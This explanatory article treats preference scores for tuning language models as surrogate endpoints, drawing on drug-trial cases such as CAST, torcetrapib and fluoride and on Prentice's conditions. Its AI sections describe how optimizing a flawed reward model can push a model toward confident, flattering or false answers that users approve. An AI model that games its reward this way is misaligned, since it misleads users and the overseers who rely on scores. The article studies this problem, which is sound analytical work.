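# Preference scores as surrogate endpoints for trustworthy AI behavior

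## What a surrogate endpoint is and what a preference score measures

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is faster or cheaper to obtain. The term comes from clinical trials, where a blood test or scan often substitutes for survival. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, similarly train and release their models based partly on preference scores, which measure how much people (or models trained to imitate people) like the answers. A high score does not establish that a model is also truthful, keeps private information private and avoids flattering its users, and a gain in the score may or may not predict a gain in these qualities. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem with drugs since the 1980s.

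### Blood pressure in place of strokes

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for "a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions, or survives". The final outcome is what the surrogate stands in for, such as death, a stroke or a fracture.

Blood pressure is a familiar example of a surrogate endpoint. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved baxdrostat, a pill for adults whose blood pressure stays high on other drugs. ACC's *FDA Update* (2026), a notice from the American College of Cardiology, cites a trial in which the drug lowered blood pressure over 12 weeks. The trial's 796 participants took one of two doses or a placebo, according to Patient Care Online (2026). Patients want to avoid strokes and heart attacks, but no controlled trial has shown that baxdrostat prevents them, according to the FDA's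 *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), the drug's official label. The agency relies instead on trials of older drugs. Those drugs work in quite different ways, but they all lowered blood pressure and reduced strokes, so the fall in pressure itself probably accounts for most of the benefit.

Measuring the final outcome directly takes far more people and time. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomized trials with 344,716 participants and a median follow-up of a little over four years. During follow-up, 4% of participants had a stroke, and lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut the risk of stroke by 13%. At those rates, 800 people would have about 32 strokes in four years, and the drug would prevent about four of them even if everybody took it. Over 12 weeks,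 the same 800 people would have about two strokes. With a trial of that size, researchers could not distinguish the drug's effect on strokes from chance, but they could easily detect its effect on blood pressure.

Surrogates save time and money, especially where the final outcome is rare. Sometimes they are also the only ethical option, because a long placebo trial would deny patients a treatment that already works. Surrogates are therefore very common. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main result, depending on the disease and the definition. They also note that a short, small trial leaves the effect on the final outcome uncertain and can easily miss harms.

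US regulators grade surrogates as candidate, reasonably likely or validated. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) generally requires a clear mechanism for validation and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on the outcome. Blood pressure is a validated surrogate for stroke, heart attack and death. By the same standard, a preference score starts out as a candidate.

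### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning means training a language model on choices between answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though people now use that name loosely for several overlapping methods, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word from large amounts of text. They usually train it first to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct version to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers collect comparisons.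 In one example from the survey, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources.

To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r, called its reward, and ties the scores to the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

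P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.8, then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.8) about 2.23, so the probability of preferring the Ramaphosa answer is 7.39 / 9.62, or 77%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same 77%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A score therefore has no natural zero, and no particular value marks an answer as good enough or safe.

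The scores come from a reward model. To build one, developers commonly take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The reward model can then score answers that no human has read. Some developers also let an AI system make the comparisons, which is cheaper but passes that system's biases on to the reward model.

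Next comes the training itself, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the language model a little toward the kind of answer that scored well. Then the cycle repeats. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, usually the SFT model. The quantity that training maximizes is

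average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved. Here β stands for optimization pressure, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and a harder push toward high scores. (Many papers use the letter β for the penalty weight itself, which is the inverse.)

This objective has an exact solution. The ideal tuned model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(β × r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer about South Africa, then at β = 1 the tuned model favors Ramaphosa by 3.3 to 1, the same odds as among the raters. At β = 5 it favors him by about 400 to 1. The raters were right in this case, but if they had preferred a pleasant falsehood 77% of the time, the model at β = 5 would assert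 it almost every time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. If tuning multiplies an answer's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, then the change in probability reveals the reward:

r(A) = (1/β) × log[tuned probability of A / starting probability of A] + a term shared by all answers to that prompt

The shared term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and train the model directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method still relies on the assumption that one number per answer captures what people want.

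### Three numbers that go by the name of preference score

During training, developers watch the reward model's average score for the language model's answers. Training directly optimizes this score, so a rise mostly shows that the optimization is working. Liu and colleagues describe the learned reward as only a surrogate for the utility that people have in mind.

Live user approval comes from people who use the product. It may be the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, or the share of side-by-side comparisons that a model wins against a rival. Its advantage is that it records users' judgments directly instead of using a reward model to predict them. But someone who asks a chatbot who governs South Africa usually doesn't know, so they are poorly placed to judge the answer.

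A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark measures the reward model itself and doesn't directly measure any chatbot. Researchers test the reward model on pairs of answers it has not seen and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Random guessing would get 50%. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained language models with a publicly available reward model that got 69%, so it didn't match the human choice on almost a third of the pairs.

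All of these numbers depend on which people were asked to do the rating. The standard Bradley-Terry setup treats raters as interchangeable, but real raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

### Trust dimensions and their tests

On the outcome side, researchers split trustworthy behavior into trust dimensions and test each one separately. The tests that Li and colleagues ran, mostly adapted from an earlier benchmark suite called DecodingTrust, are fairly typical:

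- Toxicity: the model continues about 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to draw out offensive text, five times each. An automatic detector, Perspective API, rates every continuation from 0 to 1, and the worst of the five counts.
- Stereotypical bias: the model reads 1,152 statements that stereotype 24 demographic groups, and the score is the share it agrees with.
- Machine ethics: the model reads 983 short descriptions of wrongful acts, and the score is the share it fails to recognize as wrong.
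- Truthfulness: the model answers the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, by picking one of four or five options.
- Privacy: a user gives the model a piece of personal information, stresses that it is private, and then asks for it back. There are 1,800 such prompts, and every disclosure counts as a leak.

They did not test separately for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user against the facts. A common test is to push back on a correct answer and count how often the model changes it. The bias test probably measures some sycophancy too, since a model that agrees with whatever users say will also agree with their stereotypes.

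None of these tests measures how the model behaves in ordinary use. People don't usually offer a chatbot five options that include the truth; Li and colleagues chose that format because judging free-form answers takes more labor. The toxicity detector is itself a model that can misjudge a sentence, and the personal details in the privacy test are synthetic. A TruthfulQA score is therefore a second surrogate, presumably closer to trustworthy behavior than a preference score is, whereas a clinical trial that counts deaths measures the final outcome.

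### Matching medicine to AI

The vocabulary of drug trials carries over fairly well to AI. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies it to products built on language models and treats each change to the system as the equivalent of a clinical trial.

| Medicine | Blood pressure example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Baxdrostat, 2 mg a day | A training change, such as a round of preference tuning |
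| Patient | One adult with high blood pressure | One prompt, with the model's answer |
| Trial | Drug against placebo, 796 people | One training run, with the model tested before and after |
| Surrogate | Systolic pressure at 12 weeks | Preference score |
| Death or other final outcome | Stroke, heart attack, death | Safety failure, such as a falsehood or a privacy leak |

The analogy is weakest on optimization. Baxdrostat is the same molecule throughout the trial and doesn't change in response to blood-pressure readings. A language model in preference tuning changes after every batch of answers, each time in the direction that raises the score. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model will tend to learn to produce more of it. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the answers it learned from and still be wrong about the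 ones that training steers the language model toward. Medicine has some of this too, since companies choose among candidate molecules partly by their effect on such readings, and doctors add drugs until a patient reaches a target. But these are a handful of choices, while a training run makes very many small updates.

How a patient feels counts as a final outcome in medicine, so a user's satisfaction arguably counts as one too. If a company only wants to know whether people enjoy its chatbot, a thumbs-up rate measures that more or less directly. The rate becomes a surrogate when someone uses it to judge whether the chatbot is truthful or safe.

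### Agreement between answers and agreement between changes

A preference score can track a property such as truthfulness within a single model, if the model's true answers score higher than its false ones, or across many training changes, if those that raise the score also raise truthfulness. These two checks can give opposite results. Schultzberg observes that developers usually validate their automated tests by agreement with human judgment, on single answers or across models, although a release decision depends on whether a change in the test result predicts a change in the outcome of interest.

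A preference score can rise while truthfulness falls, as a hypothetical example shows. Out of every 100 answers a model gives, 80 are true and 20 are false. Users approve of 70% of the true answers and 50% of the false ones, which makes 66 approvals. The developers then train the model to sound warmer and more confident. Now only 70 of every 100 answers are true, but users approve of 85% of the true answers and 65% of the false ones, so approvals rise to 79. The approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for true answers than for false ones both before and after the training, so anyone who checked the score answer by answer would find it informative each time.

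Ruling this out requires a set of past changes with both the score and the outcome measured for each. Such a set exists for blood pressure. Adler and colleagues pooled 48 trials and found that larger falls in pressure brought proportionally larger falls in risk. A single training run gives only one such data point. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group treats correlation across patients as necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate, and uses three heart-rhythm drugs to show why it is not sufficient.

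## Heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed the symptom and raised deaths

Doctors gave encainide, flecainide and moricizine to heart-attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats. These beats start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and many patients never feel them. But heart-attack survivors sometimes die suddenly when the ventricles lose their rhythm altogether, and frequent extra beats looked like a warning sign of this.

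### Why doctors trusted the extra beats

There was good statistical evidence linking extra heartbeats to death after a heart attack. *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* (Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky, 1982) analyzed 24-hour heart recordings from 430 heart attack survivors, 63 of whom died of heart disease within a year. About a quarter of the patients had ten or more extra beats an hour, and they were 2.6 times as likely to die as the rest.

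A badly damaged heart can produce extra beats and also kill the patient, so the beats might have been a harmless by-product of the damage. Bigger and colleagues tested this possibility and found that the beats predicted death independently of other risk factors. Bigger and others later studied 766 patients in *Do ventricular arrhythmias and left ventricular dysfunction predict mortality* (1984). After adjustment for how well the heart pumped, patients with three or more extra beats an hour still had twice the risk of death, although poor pumping was the stronger predictor.

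Bigger and colleagues also estimated that drugs could satisfactorily control about 90% of these arrhythmias. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, had already reduced deaths after heart attacks. But nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing the extra beats, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. No definitive trial had tested whether patients lived longer when a drug suppressed these beats.

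### A trial that admitted only patients who responded

The institute set up CAST to find out. A pilot study first compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, too few to show an effect on deaths. The full trial began enrolling in 1987, with 27 centers and a planned 4,400 patients, according to its registration record on Veeva, a clinical-trials database. Patients qualified if they had at least six extra beats an hour, few or no symptoms, and a heart that pumped out no more than 55% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat (40% if their heart attack was more than 90 days earlier).

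Every patient knowingly took a real drug during a run-in period before the trial. Patients entered the trial only if they tolerated a drug and it eliminated at least 80% of their extra heartbeats and 90% of their runs of several extra beats in a row. By March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 had passed. The researchers then randomly assigned those 1,727 to the drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo included 1,455 of them, and the moricizine comparison included the other 272.

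Everyone in both groups had responded to a drug during the run-in, so the groups differed only in whether they went on taking it. This was the most favorable test of the surrogate, because if suppressing extra beats protects people, it should have protected the patients who stayed on a drug that suppressed theirs.

The run-in also kept out many of the sickest patients. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, traced 318 patients who survived the run-in but were never randomized, mostly because the drugs failed or caused problems. Of these, 8.5% died or were resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, against 4% of the placebo patients. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared patients in similar health. So CAST's placebo patients had a fairly low risk to begin with, and the trial provides little evidence about patients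 who do not respond to the drugs.

### More deaths on the drugs

The researchers stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is 2.5 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The ratio was even higher for arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, with 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

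Journal Watch (1991) summarized the final count two years later, which was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. The two groups had similar numbers of new heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm problems, so even a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning.

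The researchers continued with only moricizine in a second phase, CAST-II. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. The researchers stopped that phase early too.

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality. The trial tested three drugs and could not test suppression by itself. Suppression may have done nothing, or it may have helped a little while the drugs did more harm in some other way. Either way, judging these drugs by the surrogate gave the wrong answer.

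The same misleading correlation appeared within the trial. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a 40% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, and the risk was still about a third lower after adjustment for age, heart function and medical history. An arrhythmia that is easy to suppress is probably a sign of a healthier heart, but someone who saw only this comparison could easily have concluded that the drugs were saving lives. Statisticians now use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

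### Prentice's conditions

In the same month that the researchers stopped the two drugs, a journal published the first formal test for surrogates, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989). People use a surrogate to learn whether a treatment affects the outcome without measuring the outcome itself. Prentice therefore defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "the treatment makes no difference to the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment makes no difference to the outcome".

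Nobody can check that definition directly without a large number of trials, so Prentice derived conditions that researchers can check within one. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, and read P(T | S) as the probability of T among patients with a given value of S. In the form that Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, gave them, the conditions are:

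1. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment changes the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth condition does most of the work. In CAST it would have required patients with equally well suppressed beats to die at the same rate whether they were taking encainide or a placebo. To see why the definition needs it, split the death rate under each treatment according to the surrogate:

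P(T | Z) = sum over all values s of P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

The treatment appears in both factors on the right-hand side. It can change how dangerous each surrogate value is (the first factor) and how many patients have each value (the second). A trial that measures only the surrogate measures only the second factor. If the fourth condition holds, the first factor does not depend on Z, so the treatment can change deaths only by changing the surrogate. If the condition fails, the treatment can raise or lower the first factor by any amount.

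In Prentice's terms, the treatment must not affect the outcome through a pathway that bypasses the surrogate. Chemotherapy that shrinks tumors but has life-threatening side effects fails this condition. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

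This property is called individual-level surrogacy. Within one trial, once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. Some statisticians instead use the term for the strength of the correlation between surrogate and outcome after adjusting for treatment. That correlation can stay the same even when a drug causes harm through a route that bypasses the surrogate.

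Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) constructed an extreme case in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*. Half the people in it have a background advantage, such as a strong heart, that adds an amount α to both the surrogate and the outcome. The treatment then adds 1 to everybody's surrogate and subtracts 1 from everybody's outcome. With a typical amount of random noise, the correlation between surrogate and outcome is (α² − 1) / (α² + 5). At α = 10 the correlation is 0.94, yet the treatment harms everyone. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the background advantage, which the treatment doesn't affect.

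### An invented trial

The numbers in this example are invented. The drug raises the share of patients whose extra beats are suppressed from 20% to 80%. The risk of death over the trial is 3% for patients with suppressed beats and 6% for the others.

Without the drug, the death rate is 0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 6% = 5.4%. If the drug works only through suppression, the death rate with it is 0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 6% = 3.6%. In that case, a researcher who knew only the drug's effect on suppression could have predicted the lower death rate and would have been right to recommend the drug.

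Now suppose the drug also raises every patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points in some other way. The death rate among patients on the drug is then 8% if their beats are suppressed, 11% if not, and 8.6% overall. The drug's effect on suppression is unchanged, so the researcher would recommend it again, but it would now kill about 3 extra patients in every 100.

Correlation does not reveal this problem, because in both groups, patients with suppressed beats have a risk 3 points lower than the others. To detect it, researchers have to compare patients with the same surrogate value across the two groups, as the fourth condition requires. In that comparison, the risk is 8% in one group and 3% in the other.

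### The proportion explained

A surrogate could presumably fall short of the fourth condition and still be useful. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed measuring how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

The unadjusted effect is the total difference the treatment makes to the outcome. The adjusted effect is the difference remaining between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion is 1 if no difference remains and 0 if adjusting for the surrogate changes nothing.

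Despite the name, it can also be negative or greater than 1. The table applies the formula to the invented trial for different amounts of extra risk through the other route. Effects are in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer deaths.

| Extra risk by the other route | Deaths on the drug | Unadjusted effect | Adjusted effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | −1.8 | 0 | 1 |
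| 0.9 | 4.5% | −0.9 | +0.9 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 5.4% | 0 | +1.8 | undefined |
| 5 | 8.6% | +3.2 | +5 | −0.56 |

Suppression prevents 1.8 deaths per 100 patients in every row. But the formula divides by the total effect, which shrinks to zero and then changes sign as the other route gets stronger. When the two routes work against each other, it is meaningless to say that suppression "explains 200% of the effect".

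Even without opposing routes, the estimated proportion explained is often too imprecise to use. Freedman and colleagues calculated it for a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over about seven years, 8.8% of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of those on the drug. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians use for yes/no outcomes, the drug's effect was −0.261. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year reduced it to −0.131, so the proportion explained was 1 − 0.131/0.261, or about 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%.

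They concluded that the unadjusted effect needs to be at least four times its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves an estimate. Even when the effect is that large and the surrogate explains all of it, researchers have at best about a 90% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half. The ratio was a little over two in the cholestyramine trial. CAST's death counts give a ratio of about 3.8, slightly below four, even though the excess of deaths was large enough to stop the trial.

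Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, objected to the "proportion explained" measure itself. They showed that it combines the correlation between surrogate and outcome with the ratio of the treatment's effects on the two, then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how much each measurement varies. Measuring the surrogate more precisely can therefore change the "proportion explained" even when the drug and the disease stay the same.

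### Objections to the test

The most practical complaint is that the test comes too late. Checking the fourth condition takes a trial that has already measured the outcome, and by then doctors know whether that drug works. A validated surrogate can therefore only help with later drugs. Freedman and colleagues thought that a surrogate validated for one treatment could serve for others that act through the same pathway. This is reasonable, but someone has to judge whether the pathway is the same. If extra beats had passed the test in a trial of beta blockers, the result would have been no evidence about encainide's other effects on the heart.

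The test also depends on finding no statistically significant treatment effect after adjustment, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. In the cholestyramine trial, the effect that remained after adjustment was not significant, so the data were consistent with Prentice's condition. But its standard error was 0.134, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.39 to +0.13. That interval includes both zero and −0.261, the full effect before adjustment. A separate calculation showed that cholesterol explained at least part of the benefit. Freedman and colleagues called consistency with the condition "a rather weak form of validation".

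Good surrogates can also fail the fourth condition. A man's cholesterol varies from one reading to the next, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of cholesterol's effect. Some treatment effect therefore remains even if the treatment works only through cholesterol. Molenberghs and colleagues described a hypothetical surrogate that violates the condition even though, together with knowledge of the treatment, it predicts the outcome perfectly. They found the condition appealing but doubted that it should decide whether a surrogate is valid.

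Randomization doesn't fully protect the comparison either. In CAST, researchers randomly assigned the drug but could not randomly assign suppression. Patients whose beats stay suppressed may be healthier in other ways, so matching patients on suppression can bring back the differences that randomization removed. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) make the same point about surrogates in general in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*. They note that most definitions of surrogacy still assume Prentice's condition, which they consider more plausible for several relevant measurements together than for a single one.

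Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" as well, because the surrogate must have the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment in the comparison. He cited an earlier heart-disease trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all differed between the groups, but the expected difference in deaths did not appear. The objections are mostly that it is hard to show the condition holds. But a clear failure, as in the invented trial, shows that the treatment does something the surrogate doesn't capture.

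### The condition applied to a preference score

If the outcome is whether a chatbot's answer is true, Prentice's condition requires the share of false answers among those that users approved to be the same before and after a round of training. The share among answers that users did not approve must also stay the same.

The hypothetical chatbot fails this test. After its developers trained it to sound warmer, a thumbs-up was weaker evidence that an answer was true. The share of false answers rose from 15% (10 of 66) to 25% (19.5 of 79) among approved answers, and from 29% to 50% among the rest.

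For whole models the demand is just as strict. Two models with equal scores should be equally safe, however their developers trained them.

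## A cholesterol drug that improved the blood test and raised deaths

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks by changing the cholesterol in patients' blood. The evidence for it was in some ways stronger than that for the heart-rhythm drugs, because it included genetic evidence as well as correlations across patients. The drug changed cholesterol levels much as the company had hoped, but it also raised deaths.

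### The reasoning from HDL

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) deposits cholesterol in artery walls, while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) helps carry it away. People with low HDL have more heart attacks. According to NEJM Clinician, this is true even of patients who take statins, the standard LDL-lowering drugs, and have low LDL. So a drug that raised HDL seemed likely to help patients whom statins had not fully protected.

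A blood protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into particles such as LDL, so blocking it should raise HDL and lower LDL. People whose genes make CETP less active have higher HDL, lower LDL and less heart disease, according to the review *Unravelling HDL*. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* recounts that blocking CETP also prevented artery disease in rabbits. Torcetrapib, a drug that blocks CETP, raised HDL by up to 90% in healthy volunteers, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*.

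But the gene variants change HDL and LDL together, so the genetic evidence can't show which change protects the heart.

### The ILLUMINATE trial

The ILLUMINATE trial, which reported in 2007, enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. Everyone first took atorvastatin, a statin, for 4 to 10 weeks at whatever dose brought their LDL below 100 mg/dL, as *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* describes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to add torcetrapib or continue atorvastatin alone. They planned to follow patients for about four and a half years, according to *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*.

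After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72%, from 49 to 83 mg/dL on average, and their LDL had fallen by 25%. By these readings alone, the drug looked like a great success.

Pfizer halted all development of torcetrapib on December 2, 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. The trial's safety board had found a statistically significant excess of deaths, according to a report in the EU Clinical Trials Register. The risk of death was 58% higher on the drug (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher (9% to 44%). Major cardiovascular events included coronary deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for unstable chest pain.

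Torcetrapib raised cardiovascular events by 1.2 percentage points and deaths by 0.4 points, or about one extra death for every 250 people who took it. In CAST, there was one for every 21. In a trial with 750 patients in each group, about the size of CAST's main comparison, torcetrapib would have caused about three extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

Smaller trials looked at patients' arteries instead of counting deaths. In one, 900 people with inherited high cholesterol took torcetrapib or a placebo on top of atorvastatin for two years. The drug raised HDL by 52% but did not significantly change the thickness of their neck arteries overall. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* reports that in another trial, ILLUSTRATE, artery deposits shrank most in the patients whose HDL rose most, yet the drug gave no benefit across the whole group. Perhaps the patients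 with the largest HDL increases were healthier to begin with or took their pills more reliably. As in CAST, a comparison among treated patients made the surrogate look better than it was.

### What caused the deaths

Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg on average. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt, and patients' sodium rose and their potassium fell, as expected with extra aldosterone. The drug seems to cause these effects through a mechanism other than blocking CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review, notes that it raised blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP.

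Blood pressure alone probably doesn't account for the deaths. In the trials that Adler and colleagues pooled, lowering pressure by 5 mm Hg cut strokes by 13%, so a rise of about the same size could hardly increase all deaths by 58%. ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) adds that patients whose pressure rose more died less often than those whose pressure rose less, and that deaths from causes outside the heart and arteries also increased. The evidence for aldosterone is a little stronger, since patients whose potassium fell by more than the median had a higher risk of death. But both the pressure and potassium findings compare treated patients with one another, so they are weak evidence, and the cause of the deaths remains unknown.

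The side effects also can't easily rescue the theory about HDL. The same review argues that lower LDL should have cut the risk by 25% and higher HDL by 75%, whereas the risk rose by 25%. It adds these figures up and concludes that side effects would have had to raise the risk by an implausible 125%. Risks normally multiply, which makes the required harm even larger:

1.25 / (0.75 × 0.25) = 6.7

Side effects would then have had to make patients almost seven times as likely to have an event. If HDL brought no benefit, the figure falls to 1.25 / 0.75, or about 1.7, which is much easier to believe. So most likely, torcetrapib did harm in some other way and its effect on HDL did little or nothing to offset that harm.

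### Later drugs of the same class

Three other companies took CETP inhibitors into large trials. The table gives the changes in cholesterol and what happened to patients.

| Drug | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Cardiovascular outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | 25% more events |
| Dalcetrapib | +31% to +40% | none | no benefit |
| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% | no difference |
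| Anacetrapib | +138% | −40% | fewer major coronary events |

*HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports the figures for dalcetrapib and the cholesterol changes for anacetrapib. Dalcetrapib is the cleanest test of whether raising HDL helps patients, because it did not change LDL or blood pressure. Patients did not benefit from it.

Evacetrapib's failure is harder to explain. The drug more than doubled HDL and cut LDL by almost a third, but after a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients taking it had had an event, against 12.8% on placebo. The trial might have been too short for the lower LDL to show its effect. Anacetrapib did reduce coronary events in a trial of more than 30,000 adults, with results reported in 2017. Merck still declined to seek approval because of the drug's unfavorable clinical profile, according to European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor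 after two decades of failure*.

If anacetrapib's benefit came from cholesterol, it probably came from LDL, which has a much better record as a surrogate than HDL. In the interview *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), the cardiologist Kausik Ray says that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease. No comparable set of successes exists for HDL.

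The case for obicetrapib, the newest drug of the class, also rests on LDL. The European Medicines Agency's committee recommended it in July 2026 because it lowered LDL in two year-long trials. The agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) lists high blood pressure among the drug's most common side effects. The European Commission approved the drug that September on condition that the company supply the final results of its outcome trial, PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

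PREVAIL has more than 9,500 patients. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), the developer, plans an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in early 2027. If the trial doesn't stop then, it should finish by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Sets PREVAIL Interim Analysis for Q4 2026*.

The company has pooled two earlier trials and reports 23% fewer cardiovascular events on the drug. It attributes 84.5% of that benefit to lower LDL and lower lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle. This share is similar to the proportion explained, so it deserves the same caution. In November 2026, a trial of pelacarsen, a drug that specifically lowers lipoprotein(a), found no significant reduction in cardiovascular events among 8,323 patients.

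### How surrogates fail

Bone density was misleading in a similar way. Osteoporosis makes bones thin and easy to break, and sodium fluoride makes them denser. In *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis*, Riggs and colleagues (1990) gave 202 women calcium with either fluoride or a placebo for four years. Fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35%. The two groups had a similar number of new spinal fractures, but the women on fluoride had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 in the placebo group. Fluoride had thickened the spongy inner bone but thinned the hard outer bone, and left the skeleton more fragile.

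Fleming and DeMets (1996) collected cases like these in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* and sorted them by what went wrong between treatment and outcome. Sometimes the surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. The disease, or general good health, affects both, so changing the surrogate does not change the outcome. HDL may well be such a marker.

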